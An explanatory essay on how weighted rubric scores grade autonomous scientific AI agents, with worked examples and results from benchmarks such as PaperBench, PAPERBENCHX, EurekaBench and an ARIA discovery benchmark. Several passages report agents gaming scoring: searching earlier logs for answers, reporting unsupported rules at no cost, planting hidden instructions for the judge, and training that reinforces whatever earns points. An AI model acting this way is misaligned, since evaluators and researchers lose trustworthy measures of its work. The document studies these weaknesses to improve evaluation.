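# Composite rubric scores for autonomous scientific agents, and which behaviour they reward

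## What a composite score for a scientific agent is

A composite score for a scientific agent is a single number that rates how well an AI system did a piece of research. Evaluators grade the work on several criteria, such as accuracy, honesty and economy, give each criterion a weight, and add up the weighted grades. Research groups use these scores to compare AI systems, and developers also use them to train new ones.

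A scientific agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out research steps (experiments, analysis, reporting) by itself. It is usually a language model plus software that lets the model run commands, search the web or operate instruments. The essay *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* defines an AI agent more generally, as a program that performs tasks for a user by designing its own workflow and using the tools available.

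### One run, and what it leaves behind

*An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes an agent called Albert. Albert works in a simulated world with invented laws, for example of chemistry or ecology, and has between three and six instruments. One component takes baseline measurements. Another proposes several hypotheses, each with an experiment to test it. A director component picks the most useful one, and a technician component runs the experiment as planned. The results go into a log, and the cycle repeats from the hypothesis step. Albert must submit its best theory of the world's rules within 24 hours.

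For *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) took 178 opening messages from users of K-Dense Web, a scientific agent their company operates, and ran each one under nine language models. A user might attach a table of gene-activity counts and ask which genes differ between conditions and whether the differences between batches are real. A finished run can leave an answer, data files and figures, the code that produced them, a log of every command and error, and a written report, which is sometimes the same text as the answer. But 767 of the 1,602 runs ended with no output file. Some of those tasks needed only prose, but the runs without files averaged 5.26 out of 10, against 6.68 for the others. Brueckner and colleagues warn that evaluating the prose alone would rank the nine models in nearly the wrong order.

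### Rubrics, judges and two kinds of score

To turn all this material into a grade, an evaluator writes a rubric, a list of criteria for the work. A judge, either a person or a language model, decides how far the work meets each criterion. Each criterion also carries a weight, its share of the total. If the criterion scores s₁, s₂ and so on run from 0 to 1, and the weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1, the composite score is

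S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ.

Some criteria yield an outcome score, which grades whether the result is correct. The judge can usually check this against a known answer. Other criteria yield a process score, which grades the agent's methods, checks, records and reporting. Scripps AI Enablement's *How autonomous AI scientists are evaluated* describes a process rubric, BiomniBench-DA, in which judges grade the whole course of a data analysis on six dimensions, including method selection, statistical rigour and the reliability of sources. The survey *Artificial Intelligence agents for biological research* explains why evaluators want process scores: a model can predict very well and still fail as an analyst because it cannot recover from an error or ignores the statistical assumptions of its tools.

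An evaluator does not have to add the two kinds together. *DISCOVERYWORLD* (Jansen, Côté and colleagues, 2024), a simulated environment for discovery tasks, separately measures whether the agent completed the task, which relevant steps it took, and whether the explanation it arrived at was true. *gwBenchmarks* (2026), a set of tasks from gravitational-wave astronomy, also separates the outcome from an integrity check because similar outcomes can come from very different scientific processes. The integrity check covers whether the submission is valid and whether the record supports the claims.

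In *LifeSciBench*, a set of 750 biology tasks from OpenAI, Liu, Ho and colleagues give the usual reasons for grading with a rubric instead of a simpler answer key. A response can reach the right broad conclusion but omit a caveat that a clinician would need, and a response with the wrong conclusion can contain good analysis that deserves partial credit. Itemised scores also show where a model fails. One task, for example, supplies tissue data from a cervical cancer and asks for a choice of targeted therapies. Its rubric has ten points for recognising that two clusters in the tissue are tumour, five for naming a particular protein as a target for this patient, and three for a caveat about a class of drugs that may work poorly here. LifeSciBench grades one written answer per task, not an agent's whole run, but the reasons apply more strongly to long runs, where there is more to get partly right.

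### PaperBench and its judge

The most fully documented early case is OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which had agents replicate the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, without the original authors' code. For each paper, the OpenAI team and one of the paper's authors wrote a rubric structured as a tree. The root is the whole replication, the branches are the paper's main contributions, and the leaves are requirements small enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total.

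The judge marks each leaf 1 or 0. Each parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, all the way up to the root. A leaf's share of the final score is therefore the product of the shares along its path. For example, a leaf that makes up a third of a branch that makes up half of the tree is worth one sixth of the total. The weights represent importance, not difficulty, and are a matter of judgement. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other versions of their rubrics would be just as valid.

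The leaves come in three types:

- *Code Development*: the source code appears to contain a correct implementation of some part of the method.
- *Execution*: a certain step actually ran.
- *Result Match*: the output agrees with a particular finding in the paper.

Before grading, the evaluators run the submission on a fresh machine so that they can tell computed results from numbers the agent typed in. Matching results would strictly be enough to define a replication, but the team added the other two types so that an agent could earn credit for partial progress.

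That decision affected the scores considerably. Only 566 of the 8,316 leaves test a result, though that is not their share of the weight. The best agent in the main experiment, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0% overall. It earned 35.4% of the credit for code, 1.8% for execution and 0.7% for results. The overall score therefore comes almost entirely from code that looked right to the judge, and it does not mean that the agent replicates a fifth of a paper. Human experts also scored lower on results than on code, but by a smaller factor. The best of their three attempts on a subset of three papers earned 72.4% for code and 8.9% for results. These models are old and today's agents do far better, but a rubric with the same structure can still produce an overall score made up mostly of credit for code.

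Starace and colleagues used a language model as the judge because human experts took tens of hours to grade one submission. To test it, they graded five partial replications by hand, leaf by leaf, and compared their marks with the judge's. They measured agreement with F1, which balances wrongly passed against wrongly failed leaves and reaches 1 at perfect agreement. The judge scored 0.83 and cost about $66 per paper, while random marking scored 0.49. They call the judge a reasonable stand-in for a human. Its agreement with the human graders was highest on results (0.94), lower on execution (0.82) and lowest on code (0.72).

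The judge was therefore least reliable on the type of leaf where agents earned nearly all their points. The test also did not include submissions written to fool the judge, which the team left to future work.

### PaperBenchX: only regenerated evidence counts

In October 2026 researchers at UniPat AI extended the design to other sciences with *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), which has 93 replication tasks in fields from antenna design to computational chemistry. The total is again a weighted sum over the leaves of a hidden rubric. The main change is that only files regenerated in a rerun count as evidence. PaperBench also reran submissions, but its judge could give credit for code just from reading it. PAPERBENCHX's evaluators delete every output the agent produced, restore only its submitted package in a clean environment, cut the network connection and run the package again. A claim that a simulation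 converged needs a convergence record from this rerun, and a reported measurement needs both the raw output and the analysis that derives it. The agent's report may point the judge to a file, but it cannot replace one that is missing or override one that exists.

The rubric's stages are modelling, execution and validation, the last of which covers quantitative support for the paper's claim. The ten agents averaged 62.7% on modelling, 61.8% on execution and 42.9% on validation. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, averaged 59.1% overall but passed the 90% threshold for full reproduction on only 13 of the 93 tasks. Strict evidence rules stop an agent from earning points with a persuasive report, but an agent can still get a decent average score while fully reproducing few of the tasks.

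The judge remains a weakness. The developers tested it on deliberately corrupted submissions, including some with hidden instructions to the judge, but they publish no figure for its agreement with human graders. The only judge is GPT-5.6 Sol, which the benchmark also evaluates. Brueckner and colleagues found that this model favours its own work when judging.

### Ranking agents and training them

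When evaluators rank finished agents, a flaw in the rubric gives some agent the wrong rank. That can matter to a laboratory choosing a system, but it does not change the agent.

In training, developers let a model attempt a task many times, score each attempt, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) trains an agent called Faraday this way to recreate a missing figure from a paper by running the experiments, with a judge supplying the reward from a rubric for each task. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* extracts grading criteria from published papers and uses a copy of the model in training to grade the research plans. Arcee AI's *Teaching an Open Model to Do Science* combines grounded facts, successful tool use, completion, efficiency and concision into one reward, which is a composite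 score in the full sense.

An undeserved point does more harm when the score is used for training, because training makes whatever behaviour earned it more common. Hiding the rubric also protects less. Starace and colleagues hid their rubrics from the agents so that no agent could work towards the wording, but a model trained on thousands of scored attempts can learn much of what a rubric contains without ever reading it.

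### Five criteria as a running case

The example from here on is a rubric with five criteria: accuracy, integrity, detail, efficiency and optimality. No published rubric appears to use exactly these names, though each criterion resembles ones in use.

| Criterion | Quality it stands for | A relative in use |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The results and claims are correct | Brueckner and colleagues: claims, methods, statistics, units, formulas and citations |
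| Integrity | The agent did the work it reports, kept to the rules and disclosed failures and doubts | *gwBenchmarks*: a valid submission and a record that supports its claims |
| Detail | The account is full enough for someone else to follow and check | Liu and colleagues: points for specific facts, steps and caveats |
| Efficiency | The agent spent little time, money or material | Rowstron and Chadha: score per minute of running time |
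| Optimality | The solution comes close to the best one possible | Rowstron and Chadha: quality of a designed material, out of 100 |

Accuracy mainly describes the outcome, as does optimality where someone knows the best possible solution. Integrity, detail and efficiency describe the process. When an evaluator adds these scores with weights, points for one can make up for failure on another, which is called compensation. Even a small composite allows this. In the materials task, Rowstron and Chadha combine the quality of the material with a penalty for each experiment, so an agent can score well with a slightly worse material that it found with fewer experiments. An engineer on a budget may want exactly that trade, but it is less clear that anyone would want efficiency to make up for a lack of integrity.

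### Two meanings of right behaviour

"Right behaviour" can mean reaching a correct result, or it can mean doing sound, honest work, with suitable methods, experiments that really took place, and claims no stronger than the evidence. Sound work presumably produces correct results more often than sloppy work does, but an agent can achieve either without the other.

Rowstron and Chadha add measurement noise to the experiments in their materials task, then score the final choice against the true, noiseless value. A careless agent that trusts a single lucky reading can therefore outscore a careful agent that was unlucky. In their early runs of Albert, some agents that could see the logs of previous attempts searched them instead of rediscovering the rules. An agent that copied its theory from such a log would have a correct result without having discovered anything. Their scoring also does not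 penalize false claims, so a run that finds three rules and invents two more can get the same score as a run that reports only those three.

In a PAPERBENCHX task on coupling light into an optical chip, GPT-6 Astra ran and recorded every required simulation, but its numbers did not support the paper's claim. It earned full marks for execution but only 41.9% for validation. A model can also be fairly candid about work that is not very good. The judges in K-Bench gave eight of the nine models higher marks for honesty than for scientific accuracy, by between 0.69 and 2.67 points out of 10.

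Which meaning should count for more depends partly on whether the answer is already known. An evaluator can check the result of a replication task directly, but must judge an answer to an open question mostly by the quality of the work behind it. This is a strong reason to include process criteria in the score, although open questions are also where a judge is least able to detect work that only looks sound.

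Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. So the more a ranking or a training run depends on a rubric's points, the less safely anyone can infer good science from them. Starace and colleagues spent several weeks on each rubric, working with the paper's own author, and wrote that they still could not rule out loopholes.

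## How a weighted sum lets one criterion pay for another

The composite score S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ is a normalised weighted sum. The weights add up to 1, so the total stays between 0 and 1, like the criterion scores. Raising the score on criterion i by some amount raises the total by wᵢ times that amount, whatever the other scores are. An agent that loses 0.1 on criterion i can therefore restore its total by gaining 0.1 × wᵢ/wⱼ on criterion j. The weights set this trade-off for every pair of criteria, whether or not the evaluator intended it.

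Evaluators often choose weights without considering the trade-offs they set between criteria. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, studied weighted sums in indices that rank countries and universities. The developers of such an index may ask experts to divide 100 tokens among the variables, giving more to the more important ones, and then use the results as weights. The experts judge importance, but in a weighted sum their answers determine the rates at which one variable can replace another.

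### Two invented runs

This example uses the rubric with five criteria and gives it plausible weights, though all the numbers are invented. Two agents analyse the same dataset. Run A gets the right answer but has thin notes, wastes hours of computing and leaves out a failed attempt. Run B is fast, honest and very well documented, but most of its conclusions are wrong.

| Criterion | Weight | Run A score | Run A points | Run B score | Run B points |
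|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Integrity | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Detail | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| Efficiency | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| Optimality | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.64 | | 0.66 |

Run B wins, although accuracy has twice the weight of any other criterion. Its errors lower its score by 0.32 points relative to A, but it gains 0.34 on the other four criteria. Efficiency alone adds 0.12, because B scores 1.0 where A scores 0.2, and the criterion has a weight of 0.15 (0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12). A 0.3 increase in accuracy would add the same amount (0.3 × 0.40 = 0.12), but few scientists would knowingly give up that much accuracy for B's gain in efficiency.

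How much would accuracy have to weigh for A to win? Let its weight be w and let the other four keep their proportions. On those four, A averages 0.40 and B averages about 0.967. A then leads when

w + 0.40(1 − w) > 0.2w + 0.967(1 − w),

which gives w > 0.415 or so. Moving accuracy from 0.40 to 0.42 reverses the result, and it is hard to imagine an evaluator with a principled reason to prefer one of those numbers to the other. A rule that required an accuracy of, say, 0.5 before anything else counted would also put A first, and so would a weighted product, which raises each score to the power of its weight before multiplying (about 0.55 for A and 0.51 for B).

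Raising the weight on accuracy further helps only up to a point. If accuracy has weight w, a run that gets everything wrong can still score 1 − w, and a run that gets everything right may score as little as w. A fully accurate run is therefore certain to outscore a fully inaccurate one only if w is above 0.5. The same threshold applies to integrity. If integrity has a weight of 0.20 and accuracy 0.40, a run that fabricated its data loses at most 0.20 points, as much as it would lose if its accuracy fell from 1.0 to 0.5. To ensure that other criteria can't offset either fabrication or a wrong answer, an evaluator would have to give integrity and accuracy more than half of the total weight each, which is impossible.

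Equal weights make the problem worse when a rubric has many small criteria. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy case in which one response correctly names Paris as the capital of France and another names the wrong city. The wrong response scores higher because it meets two other criteria, one for a heading and one for a friendly closing line.

### Stated weight and real influence

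The exchange rate describes only what happens to a single run when its scores change. Which criteria decide a ranking also depends on how the scores vary from agent to agent.

In the simplest case, all agents score the same on a criterion. If every agent gets 0.9 for integrity, a weight of 0.20 adds 0.18 to each total and doesn't change the ranking. The evaluator can still truthfully say that integrity counts for a fifth of the score.

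A partial version of this appears in the example code of OpenEnv's *Rubrics*, a tutorial for software that developers use to build training environments for agents. Its WeightedSum component gives a weight of 0.7 to the share of tests that a program passes and 0.3 to style, but the style function returns only 1.0 or 0.6. Bad style can therefore lower the score by at most 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, while failing every test lowers it by 0.70. Tests can change the score nearly six times as much as style can, although their weight is only a little over twice as large.

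Paruolo and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a university dean who ranks staff by the plain average of three scores, for publications, teaching and administration. If the scores are uncorrelated, and publications have a variance of 7 while the other two have a variance of 1, publications account for 7/9 of the variance in the total and the others for 1/9 each. (The 2011 text prints 1/63 for the smaller shares, apparently a slip, since the three must add up to 1.) The dean can fix this by rescaling the scores to equal variance. But if teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, perhaps because the same people are conscientious about both, the squared correlation with the rescaled total is 0.66 for each of those two and 0.23 for publications. Although the weights are still equal, a researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as publications.

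To measure influence in real indices, Paruolo and colleagues use what they call the main effect,

Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y),

where y is the total and xᵢ the score on one variable. It is the fraction by which the variance of the total would shrink, on average, if that variable were held fixed. When the relation is a straight line, it equals the squared correlation in the dean's example.

The variables' measured influence differs a lot from their stated weights. In the 2009 Human Development Index, life expectancy had a weight of 1/3 and school enrolment 1/9, yet their main effects were 0.80 and 0.81. The four variables in that index correlate so strongly that the weights, in the paper's words, "are little more than cosmetic". In a 2008 university ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had 20% of the weight but only about 9% of the influence, with the main effects scaled to sum to 1.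 In a sustainability index, two components had the same weight, but fixing one would have cut the index's variance by 67% and fixing the other by only 9%, because some of the components were negatively correlated.

Adjusting the weights does not always give each variable its intended influence. In *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017) search numerically for the weights that bring the main effects closest to their targets. They also split each variable's influence into a part that comes from its correlation with the others and a part of its own. If nearly all of the influence comes from correlation, changing the variable's weight does very little. Sometimes no suitable weights exist. When Paruolo and colleagues solved for the weights that would give each variable its declared importance, four of the five indices required at least one negative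 weight, which would lower the score for doing better on that variable.

Integrity and detail are likely to overlap in a scientific agent's rubric. A judge who reads a long, orderly log may give high marks for both, and the two then act as a single criterion for orderly records with a weight of 0.35, close to the 0.40 for accuracy. Yang and colleagues also give a small example, in which a less informative answer wins because its recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria.

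In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) analysed the Open LLM Leaderboard, a large public ranking of language models that averages six benchmark scores. They split the variation between models into independent directions and computed the effective dimensionality, 1/Σλₖ², where λₖ is direction k's share of the variation. It equals 1 if all benchmarks rank the models identically, and 6 if six directions contribute equally. Across 4,576 models, it was 1.7. Two of the benchmarks, one of varied reasoning tasks and one of exam questions in 14 subjects, had a rank correlation of 0.96, so the average counted nearly the same thing twice.

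Criteria can also conflict. Fuller records take time, so detail and efficiency might well correlate negatively. Sha and Zhao prove that if two standardised scores correlate at ρ, no positively weighted sum of them can have a correlation above √((1 + ρ)/2) with both. At ρ = −0.5 that ceiling is 0.5, and the total is a poor guide to either quality. Becker and colleagues recall that the analysts of the sustainability index found negative correlations among its components and concluded that they should be shown side by side on a scoreboard instead of added up.

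### Where the weights come from

In most published systems, people chose the weights. The 0.7 and 0.3 in OpenEnv are only an example. Programmers must supply their own weights, and the software checks only that they add up to 1.

Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DuMateBench*, grade agents on 200 office, coding and research tasks taken from real user sessions. The score for a task is

F = 0.3P + 0.7J,

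where P is the share of fixed checks that the output passes and J is a language model's rating of its quality. They give no reason for the split. It makes less difference than one might fear, because the two parts mostly agree: over the 20 combinations of agent and model in the published results, P and J correlate at 0.89, or 0.79 without the weakest combination. Swapping the weights would leave the first and last places as they are. But the combination in second place would drop to fifth, and the one in third place to ninth.

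Xiao (2026), in *ClawProBench*, is more explicit. This benchmark tests agents on 102 tasks involving files, messages, browsers and schedules, and scores each attempt as

S = G(0.65C + 0.35P)(1 − E).

C is the share of correctness points earned. P rates the process, including whether the agent gathered the required evidence and used suitable tools. G is a multiplier that falls when the agent does something unsafe, and E is a penalty for unnecessary steps. Xiao calls the weights a declared policy that puts correctness first, and says they were not fitted to human preferences. Process is capped at 0.35 so that a perfect result reached by an unexpected route loses no more than that.

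Xiao then varied the weights for the 39 sets of results that allowed it:

| Correctness / process | Rank correlation with the 0.65 / 0.35 order | Largest change in rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.964 | 14 places |
| 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.978 | 10 places |

The weights matter a great deal to the developer of the system that moved 14 places out of 39, although they seem unimportant if one looks only at the correlations. Another system's rank differed by 46 places out of 66 between average correctness alone and the full composite. Xiao warns against attributing that difference to the process score, because using average correctness alone also removes the extra weight that the benchmark gives to harder tasks.

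In ClawProBench, too, a component's influence on the score can differ widely from its stated weight. Agents averaged 0.49 on correctness and 0.84 on process. After weighting, these averages contribute 0.32 and 0.29 points, so process supplied nearly half of the average score before the multiplier and the penalty. Someone who sees only a score of 0.60 therefore cannot tell how much of it came from correct work. However, process did less to separate the agents than its weight suggests. Process scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.95 and correctness scores from 0.02 to 0.69. After weighting, the spread is 0.13 for process and 0.44 for correctness, though a few very bad runs probably widen the correctness range. The rate at which agents passed the safety checks stayed between 0.987 and 1, so differences in safety can explain little of the ranking.

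Other benchmarks produced the same rankings when their weights were changed. *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through behavioural experiments, weights its three levels of scoring at 0.15, 0.35 and 0.50. The order of the models was the same under three alternative weightings, including one that dropped the first two levels. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) gives half the score to automatic checks and half to a rubric. Four other weightings left the order unchanged, though it compared only three agents, so few other orders were possible.

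This kind of stability supports a ranking, but it is weak evidence that the weights are right. The agents tested so far may rank similarly on every criterion. Run A and Run B are a problem because each is better on different criteria. A benchmark contains no such pair if each of its current agents is either good on all the criteria or bad on all of them. Training can create such a pair, since it reinforces whatever raises the total, including gains on only the easiest criteria. Even among existing agents, the top positions are often more sensitive to the weights than the rest. When Sha and Zhao drew random weights for the six benchmarks, the leading model changed in 38% of trials, and 23 different models came first at least once. When they drew weights close to equal, the leading model still changed in 12% of trials.

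Only a few developers have used data to set or defend their weights. One alternative weighting in the consulting benchmark made each component's weight proportional to its correlation with expert acceptance of the work. The automatic checks correlated with acceptance at 0.52, and the five rubric criteria at 0.31 to 0.55. These correlations support counting both parts, but the equal split between them remained a default that the developers consider defensible. *DriveHierarchy* (2026), a benchmark for driving models, measures how strongly its subtasks correlate and makes near-duplicates share a weight to address double counting. Its developers still set the shares of the three subtask groups by hand, at 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4.

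*MBABench-2.0* (2026) tests agents on financial spreadsheets. Its developers assigned each of 129 criteria one of four levels of importance, then reduced the weights of those they expected to distinguish poorly between strong and weak agents. The resulting weights range from 0.08% for the right file extension to 10.36% for the accuracy of the final calculation. These priorities are sensible, but with so many criteria even the largest weight is small, so a spreadsheet with a wrong final figure loses only about a tenth of the score directly.

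Yang and colleagues use a language model to set the weights. For each pair of criteria, they ask it which matters more for a given question, then ask again with the order reversed to cancel any preference for the one shown first. They enter the answers in a matrix as fixed ratios and use its principal eigenvector as the weights, which approximates the weights that best reproduce all the ratios. They compared the resulting scores with labelled preferences between pairs of responses on six benchmarks. With equal weights, the preferred response scored higher between 58% and 81% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The eigenvector weights did better on all six, with the largest gain from 72.0% to 76.2%. Asking a model directly for a list of weights did worse than equal weights on two of the six.

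Those gains are modest, and Yang and colleagues chose two of the method's settings separately for each benchmark, which may make the method look better than it is. The tests also mostly involve ordinary chat responses. They suggest that weights can capture some of what people prefer, but people stating a preference may find it hard to notice when an agent's result is wrong.

### Why evaluators keep using sums

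Despite these problems, people still add criteria together, partly because everyone can read the formula. Paruolo and colleagues, who criticise sums at length, accept that index developers choose them for transparency and simplicity. Niu and colleagues publish both parts of the DuMateBench score, so anyone who dislikes the weights can recompute the table with others in a few minutes, as above. OpenEnv likewise stores the latest score on each criterion, so a developer can see during training which one is lowering the total. A single overall verdict from a judge has no separate scores to reweight or inspect.

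Sums also give credit for partial progress, which is why the PaperBench team graded code and execution as well as results. In ClawProBench the average strict pass rate, which requires success in all three attempts at a task, was 35%, so on most tasks a strict grade cannot distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. But the value of partial credit depends on what earns it. Of the 1,257 fixed checks in DuMateBench, 482 test only whether something exists in the output, such as a required file, so an agent can pass them without getting anything right.

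The strongest argument for weighted sums is probably that they help in training. Many reinforcement learning methods compare a model's attempts at the same task and reinforce those that did better than the group. If a model succeeds in one of every 50 attempts on average and developers sample eight at a time, the chance that all eight fail is 0.98⁸, or about 85%. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, those eight attempts all score the same and the model learns nothing from them. A weighted sum would usually still rank them, so the model could learn from the group even when none succeeds.

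Yang and colleagues found that even a sum with equal weights can work as a reward. When they trained three small language models this way on ordinary chat requests, all three improved on every benchmark in the study. The smallest model's length-adjusted win rate against a reference model rose from 16.7% to 19.1% with equal weights, and to 23.5% with the weights from their own method.

For a scientific agent, partial points steer training in a useful direction only if the runs that collect them are closer to a correct result than the runs that don't. If Runs A and B were two attempts by the same model, training would reinforce B.

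## Accuracy: what a correct answer shows and what it misses

In the invented example, Run A gets the right answer and Run B mostly doesn't, so Run A scores higher on accuracy. With real agents, an evaluator first has to decide what to compare with what. Three choices are common, and an agent can do well on one and badly on another.

### Three forms of the criterion

The simplest accuracy score compares the agent's answer with a known one. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) grades some simulation tasks this way. In one, the agent must find how fast atoms diffuse in molten silica, and any value within 20% of the target is correct. Grading this way takes little effort and leaves little room for dispute. But the evaluator must already know the answer, so the agent may be able to look it up or remember it, and the number alone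 doesn't show how the agent got it.

A second form tests the agent's theory on data it has not seen. Evaluators usually divide the mean squared error of the predictions by the variance of the test data, to compare results from different systems. Perfect predictions give 0, and always predicting the average gives about 1. The agent cannot pass by remembering a number, and it doesn't have to phrase its theory as the evaluator would. However, the test covers only the conditions in the test data, and a formula can fit that data without describing what produced it.

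In a simulated world, where the evaluator wrote the laws, the evaluator can also grade the agent's theory itself by counting how many of the hidden rules it recovers. A judge has to decide whether the agent's wording matches each rule, and the count leaves out any false rules the agent reports unless the evaluator subtracts points for them.

### Good predictions from poor theories

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) scores prediction and explanation separately. It uses 22 simulated worlds of moving particles with altered laws. In one world the force fades exponentially with distance, in another it periodically reverses direction, and in a third ten invisible particles pull on the visible ones. An agent places test particles, chooses when to measure them and receives slightly noisy positions. After at most 16 rounds it submits a law, written as a Python function, and an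 explanation in words.

The evaluators fit up to five free constants in the law to the data the agent collected, then run it on new particles. A language model grades the explanation against a rubric that experts wrote for that world. Where the force fades exponentially, for example, the agent must identify the fading and its approximate range to get full marks, while describing an ordinary attractive force earns 4 to 6 points out of 10. To pass a world, an agent needs a normalised error below 0.1 and an explanation score of at least 0.9.

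In the results from May 2026, GPT-5.5 had the lowest error of 11 models, at 0.002, compared with 0.01 for Claude Opus 4.7. Their explanation scores, 0.59 and 0.61, were too close to separate. But Claude Opus 4.7 passed more worlds on a single attempt, 26.4% compared with 21.7%.

Those averages are weak evidence that an agent can predict accurately without explaining well, but the pass counts are stronger. GPT-5.5 met the prediction threshold in 35 of its 55 runs on the 11 public worlds. Its pass rate means that about 24 of its 110 runs on all 22 worlds met both the prediction and explanation thresholds. Even if all 24 were on public worlds, at least 11 of the 35 runs with accurate predictions missed the explanation threshold.

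GPT-5.5's explanations stopped improving after four rounds of experiments, while its predictions kept getting better. Wiemann and colleagues think this is because the model tends to settle on a law early and then refine its constants.

The explanation score may also penalise a correct law. In a world with a "fractional" form of gravity, a Qwen model submitted an inverse-square law with a mean squared error of only 0.0005. The judge gave the explanation 5 out of 10 because it missed the fractional Laplacian, the mathematical operator that defines this world. But in two dimensions, a fractional Laplacian of order one half produces exactly an inverse-square force, with a constant of 1/(2π), or about 0.159, and the agent had estimated 0.16. If the world uses that order, the agent's law was right, and it lost half the marks for not naming the operator.

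Predictions can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the theory. In a world with ordinary inverse-square attraction, four of five GPT-5.5 runs found the right force but still failed because their code mishandled a test particle that passed straight through the centre. One program sent the particle about 250 units away.

### Agents and human scientists on the same problems

*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison on 26 real research problems, in fields from neuroscience to fusion, and adds a human baseline. Each problem starts from an observation that scientists have only partly explained. An agent has four hours to experiment in a simulator, then submits a mechanism in words and in code.

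The evaluators run the code on unseen data to measure predictive accuracy. For scientific insight, two language models work through yes-or-no questions that the researchers wrote with experts in each field, 306 in total. One set concerns Antarctic ice shelves, including why ice deforms differently under compression and extension. The judges answer yes only if they can derive the insight from the agent's mechanism, and they may use the simulator to check. They also test whether the mechanism contradicts basic assumptions of the field. For the baseline, Geng and colleagues use the mechanisms that human scientists have found so far. The October 2026 results are:

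| | Predictive accuracy | Scientific insights | Problems with a violated basic assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.7% | 26.9% | 16 of 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.9% | 25.9% | 17 of 26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.9% | 24.4% | 15 of 26 |
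| Kimi K3 | 28.8% | 25.2% | 16 of 26 |

Geng and colleagues write in their abstract that agents surpass human scientists in prediction, but on these averages the best two agents score slightly lower. The gap in insight is much larger. They attribute this to agents treating discovery as numerical optimisation, searching for whatever reduces the error without investigating why the system behaves as it does. In a task about how worms zigzag while foraging, an agent adjusted the strength of connections between neurons until its model matched the target response, then presented the tuned model as the mechanism. In a fusion task, Claude Fable 5.1 recognised that a result might be an artefact of a simulator setting but did not change the setting to check.

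The researchers also gave Claude Fable 5.1 the insight questions in advance on two problems, and the insight part of its score rose by 32.5 points on one and 15.8 on the other. This fits the idea that agents work towards whatever target they can see. It also suggests that part of the gap arises because agents aren't told which questions the evaluators will ask.

The human baseline has an advantage here because some of the insight questions come from the findings of the human research that serves as the baseline. The human scientists also had far longer than four hours, so I would not read much into the exact size of the gap between humans and agents.

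Comparisons between agents avoid both problems. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra have the same predictive accuracy but differ by 13 points on insight. When two agents worked on the same problem, the one with better predictions had the lower insight score 39.9% of the time, excluding ties. If accuracy had no bearing on insight, that figure would be about 50%. Averaged across the whole benchmark, the seven agents rank in a similar order on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Predictive accuracy can therefore separate strong agents from weak ones over many problems, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular mechanism explains anything.

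### False rules and repeated attempts

The Albert benchmark, which Rowstron and Chadha published in June 2026, scores a theory by how many of a simulated world's hidden rules it contains. There are five worlds, each with about five rules. Gemini and GPT models compare each submitted theory with the true rules and vote on the count, and humans have checked many of the results. In the chemistry world, GPT-5.5 found all five rules and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Neither model found more than three in the ecology, physics or genetics world.

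A rule counts only if the agent gets it exactly right. False rules don't lower the score. As mentioned earlier, a report of three true rules therefore ties with one that adds two false ones, even though a scientist relying on the second report has no way of knowing which two rules to ignore. Precision, the share of reported rules that are true, is 1 for the first report and 3/5 for the second. An F1 score, which would combine precision with the share of hidden rules found (3/5 for both), would be 0.75 for the first and 0.60 for the second.

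With no penalty for false rules, an agent should report every rule that has any chance of being right. Suppose instead that a true rule earns 1 point and a false one loses c points. Reporting a rule that is true with probability p then raises the expected score only if p > c(1 − p), that is, p > c/(1 + c). With c = 1, the agent should report a rule only if it is more likely true than false. Rowstron and Chadha would like to add penalties for false rules, and to grade how well the agent judges its own uncertainty and how good its evidence is.

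Their score also takes the best of three runs in each world, which makes success look more dependable than it is. An agent with a 30% chance of solving a world in one run has a 66% chance of solving it at least once in three (1 − 0.7³ = 0.657). In DiscoverPhysics, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of worlds with one attempt and 50.0% with five. Ríos-García and colleagues also calculate the chance that every attempt succeeds. For identifying molecules from their spectra, and ions in a solution, that chance fell below 5% by the fourth to sixth attempt.

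Accuracy on the best of several runs is useful if someone can recognise the best answer, perhaps with a quick test. Single-attempt accuracy is more relevant to a researcher who runs the agent once and acts on the result.

### Lookup and hypothesis testing

Ríos-García and colleagues object to scoring outcomes alone, however carefully it is done. If one agent looks up a molecule's structure and another works it out by testing hypotheses, both get full marks for the correct answer. If both answers are wrong, careful work scores no higher than fabrication. They worry that when an agent reaches a correct answer while ignoring contrary evidence, nobody knows how far to trust it on problems where no answer is available to check against.

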